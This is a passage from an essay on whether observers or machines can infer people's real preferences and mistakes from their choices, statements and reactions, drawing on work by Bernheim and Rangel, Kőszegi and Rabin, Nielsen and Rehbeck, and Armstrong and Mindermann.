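Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, their criterion never ranks options in a circle. They also prove that no other criterion draws more distinctions without overruling a choice. Their criterion can never imply that a person is better off with something she always rejects, so it excludes by definition what the negated pair implies.

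A criterion that counts one option as better than another exactly when a person always chooses it can't correct a mistake that she always makes. If a commuter takes the slower route every day, the slower route counts as better for her. The criterion also handles random slips badly. If she takes the faster route on 99 days out of 100, neither route counts as better, because she sometimes chooses each.

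Bernheim and Rangel let an observer first discard some choices, such as those a person made while confused or manipulated. This makes the criterion far more useful, but the observer again needs a way to recognise confusion. They discuss possible objective grounds for discarding a choice, and argue that the observer should justify each exclusion.

A machine that chooses on someone's behalf faces another problem even if that person never makes mistakes. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices alone can never reveal which situations make people better off, even with unlimited data. For example, a woman might always share her money when she has the opportunity. She may enjoy giving, or she may give only to avoid feeling guilty and be happier without the opportunity. A machine that decides whether to give her the opportunity can't learn which is true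 from her choices, because she already has the opportunity whenever she chooses.

### Asking people about their mistakes

People can also say which of their own choices were mistakes. In *When Choices are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2019) asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them an incentive to answer truthfully. A typical rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. The participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers let them reconsider. A majority changed their choices to follow the rules, so Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that most of the violations were mistakes.

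Here the person, rather than the observer, decides what counts as a mistake, which is an advantage over the other methods. But the conclusion assumes that her reconsidered choice is closer to what she wants than her original one. Some participants may have changed their answers only because they were embarrassed to contradict themselves. Consistency rules also can't exclude the negated pair, because if someone's preferences satisfy the rule about A, B and C, so do the opposite preferences.

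A commenter on Armstrong's 2020 essay proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. The goals behind both are the same, so any difference must come from bias. Suppose the smoker smokes on 73 days out of 100 but always says that she would rather not. An observer can conclude that her actions, her statements or both are biased, but not which. She may be giving in to a craving or telling her doctor what he wants to hear. The commenter expected approval to be less biased, for example because people give more weight to the future when they state their preferences than when they act. That is plausible but is another assumption. The commenter agreed that a machine would still need some labelled examples.

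Learning from statements also requires a model of how people produce them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether researchers can instead influence people to express their preferences in the way a model assumes. If they can, a machine will interpret people's answers more accurately. Designers must still choose a model under which those answers reflect what people want.

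Giving people information may be safer than asking them to describe themselves. In a discussion under *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one participant noted that an alien might conclude that humans don't want to be rich, because they pass up so many profitable trades. Another replied that the alien could point out a trade to someone and see whether she takes it. If she does, she probably hadn't noticed it before. This test works well for oversights, as with the tourist and the garden, but doesn't help with the smoker, who already knows what cigarettes do.

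### Why people agree about each other

People infer each other's goals every day, so this may seem too pessimistic. Most of Alice's friends would see at once that she cares about her paper and is putting it off, and they would agree with each other. If they can infer her goals, perhaps a machine can too.

Armstrong and Mindermann attribute people's frequent agreement about a person's goals and mistakes to shared assumptions. Their impossibility result applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who reach the same conclusion from the same behaviour must be relying on something besides that behaviour. Their agreement therefore isn't independent evidence that the conclusion is right, because people who shared a wrong assumption would also agree.

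Lewis's account of desire offers a good answer to this. He thinks the common-sense principles for interpreting people define words like "belief" and "desire". If so, the principles aren't guesses about a hidden fact that everyone might have got wrong. Someone who concludes that all humans hate whatever they pursue has started using the word "desire" for something else, rather than discovering a surprising truth about human desires. Armstrong and Mindermann could accept this, since a machine would still have to get the principles from people.

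A shared definition of a mistake settles only the cases it covers. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that how an observer divides behaviour into goals and mistakes reflects the observer's culture, personality and history. A machine that adopted common human assumptions could safely conclude that Alice wants to finish her paper. It would have much weaker grounds for overruling the woman in labour, because people who share those assumptions can still disagree about which of her choices was the mistake.
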